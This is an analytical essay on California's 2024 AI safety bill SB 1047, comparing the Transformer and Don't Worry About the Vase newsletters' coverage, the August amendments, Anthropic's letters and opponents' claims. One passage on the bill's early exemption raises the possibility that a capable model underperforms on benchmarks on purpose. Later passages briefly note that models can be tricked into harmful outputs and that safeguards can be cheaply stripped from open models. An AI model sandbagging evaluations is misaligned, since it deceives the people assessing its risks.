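# Transformer and Don't Worry About the Vase on California's SB 1047 in 2024

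## What was SB 1047, and who were the two writers following it?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed legal safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

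Two newsletter writers followed the bill closely and argued for it. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist in London, wrote Transformer, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in New York, wrote Don't Worry About the Vase.

### What the bill required

Nearly everything in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), depended on the term "covered model". Until 2027 this meant a model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that further trained (fine-tuned) someone else's covered model became the developer of a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the thresholds for operations, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which were adjusted only for inflation. No regulator could therefore have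 extended the law to a model built from scratch for $20 million.

The bill's duties were meant to prevent "critical harm". This covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. In every case, the covered model or a copy derived from it had to cause the harm or materially enable it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count, so a chatbot that repeated a chemistry textbook would not have put its developer in breach.

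Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for managing the risk of critical harm. The protocol had to lay out a testing procedure, explain how the tests allowed for later modifications to the model, and describe the conditions for a shutdown. It had to be detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish the protocol, redacting it only to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

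A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement safeguards. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law. In judging it, a court could consider the protocol's quality, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' protocols. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the company could not release the model.

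Under the bill, a developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of a critical control. Each year its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign a statement of compliance, and from 2026 the company had to hire an independent auditor. The bill also protected employees who took concerns to the state from retaliation, even when the model they were worried about was too small for the bill's other rules to apply.

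Enforcement lay mainly with the Attorney General, in civil court. Fines on a developer could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold that comes to $10 million and $30 million, modest sums for a company able to spend $100 million on one training run. The fines also applied only where the violation had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The more powerful tool was probably the injunction. As the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) pointed out, a court could order a developer to fix an unreasonable risk before any critical harm occurred. (The institute is an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI.)

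Open-weight models fit awkwardly into this scheme. Some companies, including Meta, publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Anyone can then download, run and modify the models, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The final text had no separate rules for open-weight models. Its shutdown duty covered only models and copies that the developer still controlled, so a company would not have had to shut down copies on other people's machines. But the duty of reasonable care extended to derivatives of a covered model, regardless of who held them. A developer that published its weights would therefore have had to consider in advance what strangers might do with them.

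### The votes and the two sides

In September 2023, Wiener prepared for SB 1047 by introducing an "intent bill", a placeholder meant to attract co-sponsors, according to *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary*. The dates and votes below come from the action log in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page on the legislation-tracking site FastDemocracy.

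| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate | – |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it | 32–1 |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments | 11–3 |
| 28 August | The Assembly passes it | 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The legislature sends it to the governor | – |
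| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | – |

Other counts of the Assembly vote have been published. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg on the day, gave 41–9, and a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, gave 49–15. The bill passed comfortably by any of these counts. The rise in Senate no votes, from one in May to nine in August, is more significant. The log also lists ten amended texts between the first version and the last, so whether a statement about the bill's requirements is accurate can depend on which month it describes.

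Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, which in California means they promoted it alongside its author: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. After the veto, they jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Tech Brew (2024) listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning, among the backers, and named the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) as the biggest opponents. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta and Google wrote to lawmakers against it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, OpenAI also opposed it, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favour it late. More than 150 organisations and individuals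 opposed the bill. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* cited a Senate analysis in which opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one.

### The two newsletters

Hashim ran Transformer almost alone in 2024, with an occasional piece by someone else. Its core was a weekly briefing. In an interview for *38.4* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he said he tried to make the briefing as comprehensive and as quick as possible, with about a sentence on each item and a little more on the big stories. He said its readers included people in the AI field, many journalists and "quite a lot of policymakers". He also published his own reporting and commentary, and was open about having a point of view, since he did this partly to bring out arguments that he thought were good and that nobody had yet put simply.

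Hashim's *Transformer Weekly — July 26* covered the news in brief, with links for readers who wanted more. It gave a few lines to Anthropic's objections to the bill as it then stood. Much further down, among items on lobbying, it reported a poll in which 59 percent of Californian voters supported SB 1047 and 20 percent opposed it. Hashim did not say who ran the poll or how the question was worded.

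Hashim had worked in both journalism and advocacy. He had been at the financial news service Finimize and the technology site Protocol, and then was a news editor at The Economist. He left that job to become head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to Talking Biz News. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members think advanced AI could be catastrophic. By the time of the fight over SB 1047, he was journalist-in-residence at Tarbell, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters who cover AI, and he told Filan that he was also its grants director.

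It is less clear who funded Transformer in 2024. Its current About page names Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main funder, but that may not reflect its funding in 2024, because the page describes a publication with a newsroom and Hashim was still advertising for a managing editor and a reporter in April 2025. The connection matters because Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety, as Goldman (2024) noted in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, and that centre's sister organisation was a sponsor of the bill. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, last updated in September 2025, bars funders from having any say over stories and commits the newsletter to disclosure when it reports on them. It is not known whether Hashim worked under the same written rules in 2024.

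Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes about five posts a week for Don't Worry About the Vase, most of them on AI and many of them very long. He quotes other people at length and answers them point by point. His rule on legislation is "read the bill," which he abbreviates to RTFB.

Mowshowitz's first post on the subject, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, is long and explains clearly what each section of the bill did. He judged the introduced text a good-faith effort and "net helpful", but raised objections that few critics shared. He thought the fines were too small. He also thought the shutdown duty would fail in an emergency that required a full shutdown, because it covered only copies in the developer's possession. Wiener had presented the plan for a public computing cluster as one of the bill's attractions, but Mowshowitz thought it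 was a terrible idea.

That made Mowshowitz a reference for people who did not want to read the bill themselves. Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, started out sceptical of any AI law from California. In *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he passed on Mowshowitz's verdict that it was "actually a pretty good bill". The Future of Life Institute listed one of Mowshowitz's posts as further reading in its press advisory. Any mistake in his reading of the bill would therefore have spread to other people. Mowshowitz conceded in *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* that it would be surprising if the post contained no errors.

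On his current About page, Mowshowitz says that everything is free to read, paid subscriptions are in effect donations, and he consults for $1,000 an hour, or half that for non-commercial projects he considers clearly beneficial. Clients can also commission posts. He names no employer, donors or clients. He calls himself a journalist but follows looser rules than most. A source may declare something off the record after saying it, and he warns that he cannot fully check every fact. Transformer's present policy is stricter on both points. Like Transformer's policy, these statements were made later and may not match his practice in 2024.

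Neither man had a known financial stake in the bill. Both already believed that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, which probably made them more favorable to SB 1047 than a neutral observer would have been.

### When each of them was writing

Mowshowitz had been writing about the bill for some five months before Hashim's first article devoted to it, which appears to be that of 10 July. (Transformer's weekly briefing may have carried a line or two earlier.) Their main pieces ran in this order:

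- **February:** Mowshowitz's *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, written soon after the bill's introduction.
- **Spring, before the Senate vote of 21 May:** his long *Q and A*, and a shorter version for the magazine Asterisk, Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*
- **6 June:** Zvi (2024), *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an unhappy response to that month's amendments.
- **10 July:** "Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill", which Transformer ran as a report on a16z, Y Combinator and the trade groups.
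- **26 July:** Hashim's briefing with the Anthropic item and the poll.
- **9 August:** Hashim's *Transformer Weekly — Aug 9*, with the fight over the bill as its top story.
- **20 August:** Zvi (2024), *Guide to SB 1047*, a fresh reading of the whole text in a short and a long version.
- **Late August:** Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a round-up of who stood where as the session closed.
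- **6 September:** a Transformer briefing that led in part on "a wave of endorsements" for the bill.
- **September, before the veto:** an attack on a16z's campaign that Hashim wrote with the journalist Garrison Lovely, Lovely's *Lies and deception*.
- **After 29 September:** Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece. Mowshowitz wrote about the veto as well.

Timing limits both writers' accounts. Hashim's coverage began when the industry's campaign did, and the campaign was his main subject from the start. On 9 August he announced a break from the weekly briefing until September. The Appropriations vote, the largest set of amendments and both final floor votes all came during that break. Mowshowitz's *Guide* appeared one day after the legislature published the amended text of 19 August, so his newsletter is the better source for a close account of that fortnight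 as it happened.

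## What did the August amendments and Anthropic's letters change?

The bill Newsom vetoed was much milder than the one Wiener had introduced. A single set of amendments in August removed its planned regulator, its perjury clause and most of the state's power to fine a company before any harm had occurred. Many of these changes followed a list of proposals that Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude, had sent to the legislature about three weeks earlier.

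### The bill before August

In February, Mowshowitz worried that the bill was too weak. He expected it to help on balance, but wrote, "If you want to ignore this law, you probably can." One loophole he saw was the "positive safety determination", which exempted developers from most of the bill's duties if they could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities in a model before training it. As he read the text, a developer might qualify just by predicting that its model would score below an existing one on standard benchmarks, and he thought benchmark scores were too easy to manipulate. A company could leave out training data that would have raised its model's score. The older model's developer might have inflated that model's score, making it easy for the new one to score lower. A capable enough model might even underperform on purpose.

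More basically, he was "generally against California trying to act like" the federal government. He thought the state could probably impose its will on the biggest companies for the time being, but that once models became dangerous, a developer with enough to gain might ignore California, and Congress might by then have passed nothing of its own. He saw no reason for the state to be involved in the public computing cluster, which he had called a terrible idea, and noted that the bill gave it no budget.

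The February bill covered any model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks. It had no dollar threshold. Mowshowitz thought at most three existing models were good enough to count: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and perhaps Claude. But Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, concluded that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models.

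LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists eight revisions between 20 March and 3 July. The early revisions kept the bill's basic structure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes the 20 March version, still describes a new state oversight body and a public computing cluster. But the definition of a covered model kept changing. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's August guide, the test based on 10^26 operations was replaced by one based on "equivalent capability", meaning the capability that much computing would have produced in 2024, and "everyone hated that". Someone then proposed letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold, and critics predicted that the division would never raise it or would secretly want to lower it. The $100 million figure was a response to those fears.

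The $100 million figure was in the bill by 3 July at the latest, since Anthropic treats it as already there in its July letter. It was probably added on 5 June, the day before Mowshowitz complained that the bill had been weakened. The figure gave small developers certainty, but it also exempted a model that matched the frontier on a $30 million budget, which the capability test would have covered. And because computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys a more powerful model each year.

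The final text also dropped the positive safety determination. Mowshowitz thought the bill's opponents had caused its removal without understanding that this exemption only narrowed the bill.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It headed the letter "support if amended". Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) first reported the letter two days later.

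Anthropic agreed with the bill's purpose. It thought that private companies had too little incentive to manage catastrophic risks, and it approved of safety and security protocols, which resembled a policy it had already adopted. But it opposed letting the state judge the contents of those protocols, and sue over them, before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy, and the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that a new agency that had never built a frontier model could easily be wrong about which precautions work, and companies would then have to comply anyway.

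Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only against a company that failed to write, publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that this differs from blaming a manufacturer for a terrorist's use of its laptop, which no court would do, because a developer can train a model to refuse, while a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent the misuse.

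Deterrence works poorly for the worst outcomes. A company that has caused tens of billions of dollars in damage may be unable to pay, and Mowshowitz also raised the possibility that nobody would be left to sue.

The letter also listed many specific changes. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and AI models, and remove the duty on cloud providers to check the identity of very large customers. It asked for narrower whistleblower protections, and for 15 days rather than 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic promised to support the bill if the legislature made all of its changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature made only some of them.

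### What changed in August

The Appropriations Committee approved the amendments on 15 August, and the new text appeared four days later. Nathan Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so he had reason to present the changes in a good light, but his account of what changed matches the final text.

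| Subject | Before | After | Did Anthropic ask for this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care, judged partly by the quality of the protocol | Yes, in substance |
| Fines on developers | Possible without any harm | Only after actual harm or theft, or for an imminent threat to public safety | Largely |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board | Yes, but it wanted the agency to have less power |
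| Statements of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | Under existing law on false documents | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent dollar floor | New developer only above $10 million | Partly |
| Protocol | Full copy to the regulator | Redacted copy to the public, full copy to the Attorney General on request | Yes |
| Details of specific tests | Before training | Before release | Yes |
| Uniform pricing | Required | Dropped | Yes |

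Most of the amendments loosened the bill, but one added a requirement that companies publish their protocols. Under the earlier text, only the regulator would have seen them. With the regulator removed from the bill, outsiders became the main check on the protocols' quality. Anthropic had also asked for the publication requirement.

Anthropic lost on several points. The California Legislature kept the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and a catch-all category of "other grave harms" that the company had called vague. Employees could still report a dangerous model to the state even if their employer had broken no law. The state also gained power over auditors. The Frontier Model Division could only have offered them guidance, but the Government Operations Agency, which took over its work, would write binding rules.

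The legislature arguably limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act before any harm occurred if a developer never published a protocol or lied about following one. Under the final text, the Attorney General could only seek a court order against such a developer unless there was damage or an imminent threat.

### A $150 million model

Under the final bill, a developer that spends $150 million on computing for one training run could be fined up to $15 million for a first violation and up to $45 million for a later one.

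If the company releases the model without ever writing a protocol and nothing bad happens, the July version would have let the state sue it for a penalty, but the final version allows only an injunction. If the company's own tests show the model giving real help with a biological weapon and the company releases it anyway, that is plausibly an imminent threat to public safety, so either version allows a fine before anyone is hurt.

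In a third case, the company skips a required safeguard, and as a result criminals use the model to steal $2 million. This is far short of a critical harm, but theft of any size was enough for a fine, so the fine could exceed the loss. Mowshowitz mistakenly wrote in the shortest summary in his guide that a fine required a critical harm. He quoted the correct clause further down, but anyone who read only the summary would have thought the bill weaker than it was.

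If another firm spends $4 million fine-tuning the model, it has no duties as a developer, and the original company remains responsible for having taken reasonable care over what others might do with its model. If the second firm spends $12 million and also meets the operations threshold, it takes on the duties itself. If it spends $12 million but uses fewer operations, responsibility stays with the original company. That responsibility does not cover everything the second firm does. Calvin explained that the original developer has not "materially enabled" the harm if a malicious firm could just as easily have built its dangerous model from scratch.

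Anthropic instead proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For this model the threshold would have been $15 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the $12 million job.

The $4 million case depends on reading the bill sensibly, because the drafters seem to have made a mistake. Their definition of a fine-tuned "derivative" covers copies whose fine-tuning cost *exceeds* $10 million, when they must have meant less than $10 million. Under the literal wording, the $4 million version is neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, and nobody is clearly responsible for it. A court would probably have corrected the mistake, since the bill also required judges to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. Mowshowitz gave the intended meaning in his guide without mentioning the problem.

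### Too weak, too strong, or about right

In his guide, published on 20 August, Mowshowitz called some of the changes "strict improvements", including the removal of the uniform pricing clause, whose economic drawbacks he had seen in February. But he called it "a big compromise" and "rather scary" to drop the early fines and hold back serious penalties until after large harms had taken place. He also regretted the loss of the Frontier Model Division, because he thought the government badly needed people who understood these systems.

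He still concluded that this was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". That was a warmer verdict than February's, even though the bill now had fewer of the enforcement powers he had wanted. The reason seems to be that he had come to value it as a transparency bill, which is how he described it at heart. Companies would have to publish their safety plans and test results, so outsiders could find flaws in them and a plaintiff could later show a court what the company had promised. He would have preferred a stronger bill, and thought the risks justified one, but he believed the amendments had reduced the bill's downsides more than its benefits. He agreed that a federal law would be better, but he despaired of getting one and no longer had much patience with the argument for waiting for Congress.

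Dean Ball had hoped for a compromise and thought Anthropic's July letter was sensible. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he concluded that the compromise had failed. He wrote that the Frontier Model Division "still exists in all but name" because its successors would issue guidance that companies would in practice have to obey. He also feared that the reasonable care standard would become close to strict liability, under which a developer is liable for harm however careful it has been. On his reading, Anthropic had wanted the quality of the safety plan to largely decide who was liable, but the final bill made it one factor among several.

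Ball's argument about the guidance was stronger than his argument about liability. Developers had to "consider" the state's guidance, and a company that ignored it would have had to justify that in court. But the bill made liability depend on a failure of care, so his fear was a prediction about how juries would behave. One of his examples was also misleading. He wrote that critical harm included giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which almost any current model could be tricked into doing, but he left out the bill's damage threshold and its exception for publicly available information.

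Ball's deeper disagreement with Mowshowitz was mainly about when to legislate, so no amendment could have settled it. Ball granted that if AI had become dangerous enough, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" of dealing with it. He did not think that had happened yet, and he thought public policy should respond to known facts rather than forecasts. Mowshowitz thought that waiting for the facts would mean writing the law after a catastrophe, hastily and badly.

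Others thought the amended bill no longer served its purpose. In *California SB 1047*, Rob Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that mainly campaigns for disclosure of AI training data. They compared the amended bill to punishing an offshore oil company for negligence only after a spill, and worried that legislators would pass it and then think they had dealt with AI. Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told KQED after the veto that the bill had been "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic.

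The amendments weakened the bill, but less than Eleveld and Jaisimha claimed. The Attorney General could still seek a fine for an imminent threat and an injunction for any violation, whereas they wrote that he could now sue only after a model had caused harm. It is less clear how useful the injunctions would have been. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant one only where a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, a standard he called high but reachable. A court might well have found that a company quietly skimping on its testing did not meet that standard.

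### Anthropic's letter to Newsom

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the new version of the bill was "substantially improved", to the point where "we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs" (Anthropic, 2024). But he added that the company was "not certain of this", and he described the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill".

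Amodei thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. He most liked the requirement that companies be honest about their safety protocols, which he considered a major improvement with "very little downside". His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before harm occurred. He thought the new audit rules might reintroduce it indirectly, and he called the injunction power, which the Transparency Coalition had overlooked, "a vector for overreach". He also complained that the bill kept the customer checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections. If Newsom signed the bill, Amodei wanted the state to concentrate on catastrophic risks and not use the law for unrelated goals.

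In his letter, Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Fortune (2024) accurately reported that Anthropic had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Astral Codex Ten later described Anthropic as coming out "in support", which fairly reflects the letter's leaning but overstates the company's commitment.

Mowshowitz was grateful for the letter and thought its details were more favourable than its cautious opening, but he disputed "halfway". By his count, Anthropic had got three of its six major requests in full and most of two others, and had lost only on the customer checks. Of its nine minor requests, it had got five in full, part of three more, and nothing on the reporting deadline. Weighting the requests by importance, he estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75 percent of what it asked for. His count looks generous on whistleblowers. He must have scored that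 request as at least mostly granted, but Amodei listed it among the things the legislature had not addressed, and the final text is closer to Amodei's account. Still, "halfway" understates amendments that removed the regulator and most of the early fines. Mowshowitz was baffled that a company so worried about catastrophe was so afraid of any enforcement before a catastrophe happened.

Hashim wrote much less about all this. On 26 July, he made Anthropic's first letter one of his top stories, writing that the company "came out against SB 1047 in its current form". He summarised the objections fairly in a few sentences, without judging them. But he did not mention that Anthropic had promised to support the bill if it got its amendments, so the letter reads like plain opposition.

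The amendments and Anthropic's letter to Newsom both came during Hashim's break, when Transformer published nothing. When the briefing returned, it reported the bill's passage and new endorsements from academics, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Jan Leike, but not the amendments or Anthropic's change of position. In his essay after the veto, Hashim defended the bill partly by saying that companies would be liable only if they had not taken "reasonable care". He did not mention that this standard had been added to the bill six weeks earlier.

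## Was the campaign against the bill built on false claims?

The campaign was built partly on false claims. The most alarming one, that developers could go to jail when other people misused their models, was not true of any version of the bill. Some other claims had been true in February but were out of date by the summer, and one rested on clumsy wording that the legislature later fixed. Opponents also had good arguments that did not depend on any mistake. Hashim and Mowshowitz both accused a16z of deliberate dishonesty, but neither proved it.

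### The campaign from June to August

The bill passed the Senate almost unopposed, and serious resistance began in the Assembly. In June, Y Combinator published a letter against it from startup founders. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter "the voice of 'Little Tech' in California" and said founders had produced it in under 48 hours, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed it.

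The founders warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". They thought that the shutdown and testing rules might effectively ban open-source AI and that companies would leave California to escape the law. They also doubted that 10^26 operations would remain a good measure of what a model could do.

Wiener (2024) replied to Y Combinator and a16z on 1 July. He called the jail claim "categorically false" and said that leaving California would not help a company that still did business there. He accepted that the worry about the computing threshold was reasonable, and complained that neither firm had sent him detailed proposals. But he wrongly told them that the Attorney General could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs", when the text at the time also allowed court action over an imminent threat to public safety.

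In a 14-page letter of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered him point by point. Its best argument was that executives would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, to how much harm a model might cause, which nobody can know precisely. The firm predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, so the statements would be of little use to the state, and that startups would have to pay outside counsel for work that big companies could do in-house.

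a16z also argued that no standard tests of AI safety existed for auditors to apply, and that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism, much like a backdoor in encryption. More fundamentally, it objected to regulating development at all. American technology law usually takes effect when a product reaches consumers, whereas SB 1047 would cover developers who never released anything. Building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes, and a16z wanted the law to punish bad conduct rather than single out a technology.

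The firm argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it would burden interstate commerce far more than it would benefit California. It pointed out that the bill did not require a developer to have any connection with the state, despite Wiener's assurance about companies "doing business in California". The official summary of the June text supports a16z on this, since it defines a developer simply as someone who trains a covered model. No court ruled on the constitutional question, because the bill never became law.

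More opponents spoke out in August. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist known for her work on image recognition, wrote in Fortune that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener opposing the bill, then joined Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and other members in a letter to Newsom. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and the members of Congress in a statement calling the bill "ill informed".

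OpenAI sent its letter on 21 August, the same day as Anthropic's letter to Newsom. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI argued that AI regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California. The Markup found that Meta, Microsoft and Google barely mentioned the bill's whistleblower protections in their long letters to lawmakers.

### Five claims and the text in force

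The Assembly published amended texts on 5 June, 20 June, 3 July and 19 August, according to FastDemocracy's log.

| Claim | February text | Text when opponents made the claim | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove their models are safe | False, though one exemption set a demanding test | False | False |
| Developers could be jailed for others' misuse | False | False | False |
| The shutdown rule bans open-weight models | Probably false | Probably false, but the wording was unclear | False |
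| Startups carry the burden | Partly true | Mostly false | Mostly false |
| Developers must obey federal guidance | True for some | False | False |

a16z said the bill required developers "to prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. Hashim and Lovely replied that the bill had "only ever asked for" reasonable assurance. That was true of the text at the time, which defined reasonable assurance as something less than certainty, but not of the February version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That version had no such definition, and its positive safety determination required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability and to certify this under penalty of perjury.

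Certification was a condition for an exemption. A developer who could not certify a model could still build it, but had to follow the full set of safety duties. Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, an interview published in June, instead presented certification as something every developer "would need" to do before training. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an independent check of the opponents' claims, concluded that this misreading probably helped to get reasonable assurance removed from the bill.

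**Jail.** Perjury in California means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. In the June interview, a16z said that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the regulator could lead to jail, which was accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate. The founders' letter did not mention lying, so on this point Y Combinator misled people more than a16z did. Brookings noted a more modest worry, that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the perjury clause, but added that convictions are rare because intent is hard to prove.

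The shutdown requirement in the February text applied to copies of a model on computers in the custody or control of "a person", presumably meaning the developer. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that on 5 June Wiener added an exemption for openly licensed models. The 20 June text replaced that wording with a requirement that a developer be able to shut down "a covered model" and "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Only the second item was limited to what the developer controlled.

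a16z pointed this out in its August letter, and on a literal reading it was right. There was a good answer, though. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a copy on a stranger's computer fell under the second item, and the developer did not control it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) clearly understood the bill this way, because it told the open-source community to "rest easy". But Brookings, which was otherwise hard on the opponents, found the wording ambiguous, and it was still in force when Li's article appeared. The August amendments added the missing limit. Hashim and Lovely called the claim false on the strength of Wiener's word, and did not mention the ambiguity.

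Open-weight developers had a better argument than the one about the shutdown rule. The June text made the original developer responsible for versions of its model that others had fine-tuned, even with almost a third as much computing as the original training. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such versions. GPT-4's training used about 13 trillion tokens (short chunks of text), according to leaked figures, while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 begins to change a model's behaviour. Brookings added that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill did not ban open-weight models, but it could have made releasing a dangerous one legally risky.

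The bill's February performance test could have covered small companies, but by July the $100 million threshold had mostly fixed this. a16z replied that AI startups routinely spent more than that on training, but its evidence was that some had raised more than $100 million, which doesn't show that they spent that much on computing for one model.

The firm was right that fine-tuning had no dollar threshold at the time. But it did have a computing threshold, and a16z could name only three models whose entire training had used that much computing: Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning at that threshold would have cost about $30 million. The price would have fallen over time, and the regulator could have lowered the threshold from 2027, so there was some reason to worry about later years. The $10 million minimum added in August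 addressed that concern.

a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. This was false, because someone who made smaller changes did not count as a developer. Startups could still have been affected indirectly, for example if a court shut down a model that their products relied on.

The members of Congress told Newsom that companies would have to "adhere to voluntary guidance" from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that this guidance did not yet exist. The February version of the bill did require developers without the exemption to "implement all covered guidance", which included NIST's. Benesch, a law firm, described the early text in much the same way. But the Assembly committee's detailed summary in June doesn't mention this duty, and the final text only required developers to "consider" such guidance.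 NIST had also published a general framework for managing AI risks in January 2023.

a16z made a subtler argument about the state guidelines planned for open-source developers. Courts often treat official guidelines as evidence of what is reasonable, so a company might feel bound by them even if they were voluntary. Dean Ball later made a similar objection to the amended bill. It was a fair prediction about how the law might work, but the members of Congress had described a legal duty that no longer existed.

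### Hashim followed the money

Hashim mostly asked who was opposing the bill and what they stood to gain. On 10 July he reported that a16z and Y Combinator had joined several trade groups in trying to stop it. Five days later, Transformer reported that a group funded by Meta had spent more than $150,000 on Facebook advertisements against AI regulation in general.

Commenting on that week's interventions in his Transformer briefing of 9 August, Hashim wrote that Li had not disclosed that a16z was an investor in her new company, which had raised $100 million. He added that Google, another opponent of the bill, was Lofgren's "biggest donor", and that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, had made Lofgren's letter to Wiener public by posting it on Twitter. Hashim suggested that a16z had "perhaps" helped to write or distribute the letter.

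The point about Li was the strongest. Her article was about a bill that one of her investors, a16z, was fighting, and readers should have been told of that connection. The connection does not show that a16z changed her mind or supplied her arguments.

Hashim did not fully explain the word "donor." American companies cannot give money directly to candidates for Congress. Rankings that list a company as a donor usually combine gifts from its political action committee, which collects voluntary contributions, with gifts from individual employees, who are asked to name their employer. Google could therefore top Lofgren's list largely because many of its employees gave her money, which would not be surprising, since she represents part of Silicon Valley. The ranking shows a connection, but on its own it is weak evidence that Google influenced her position on the bill.

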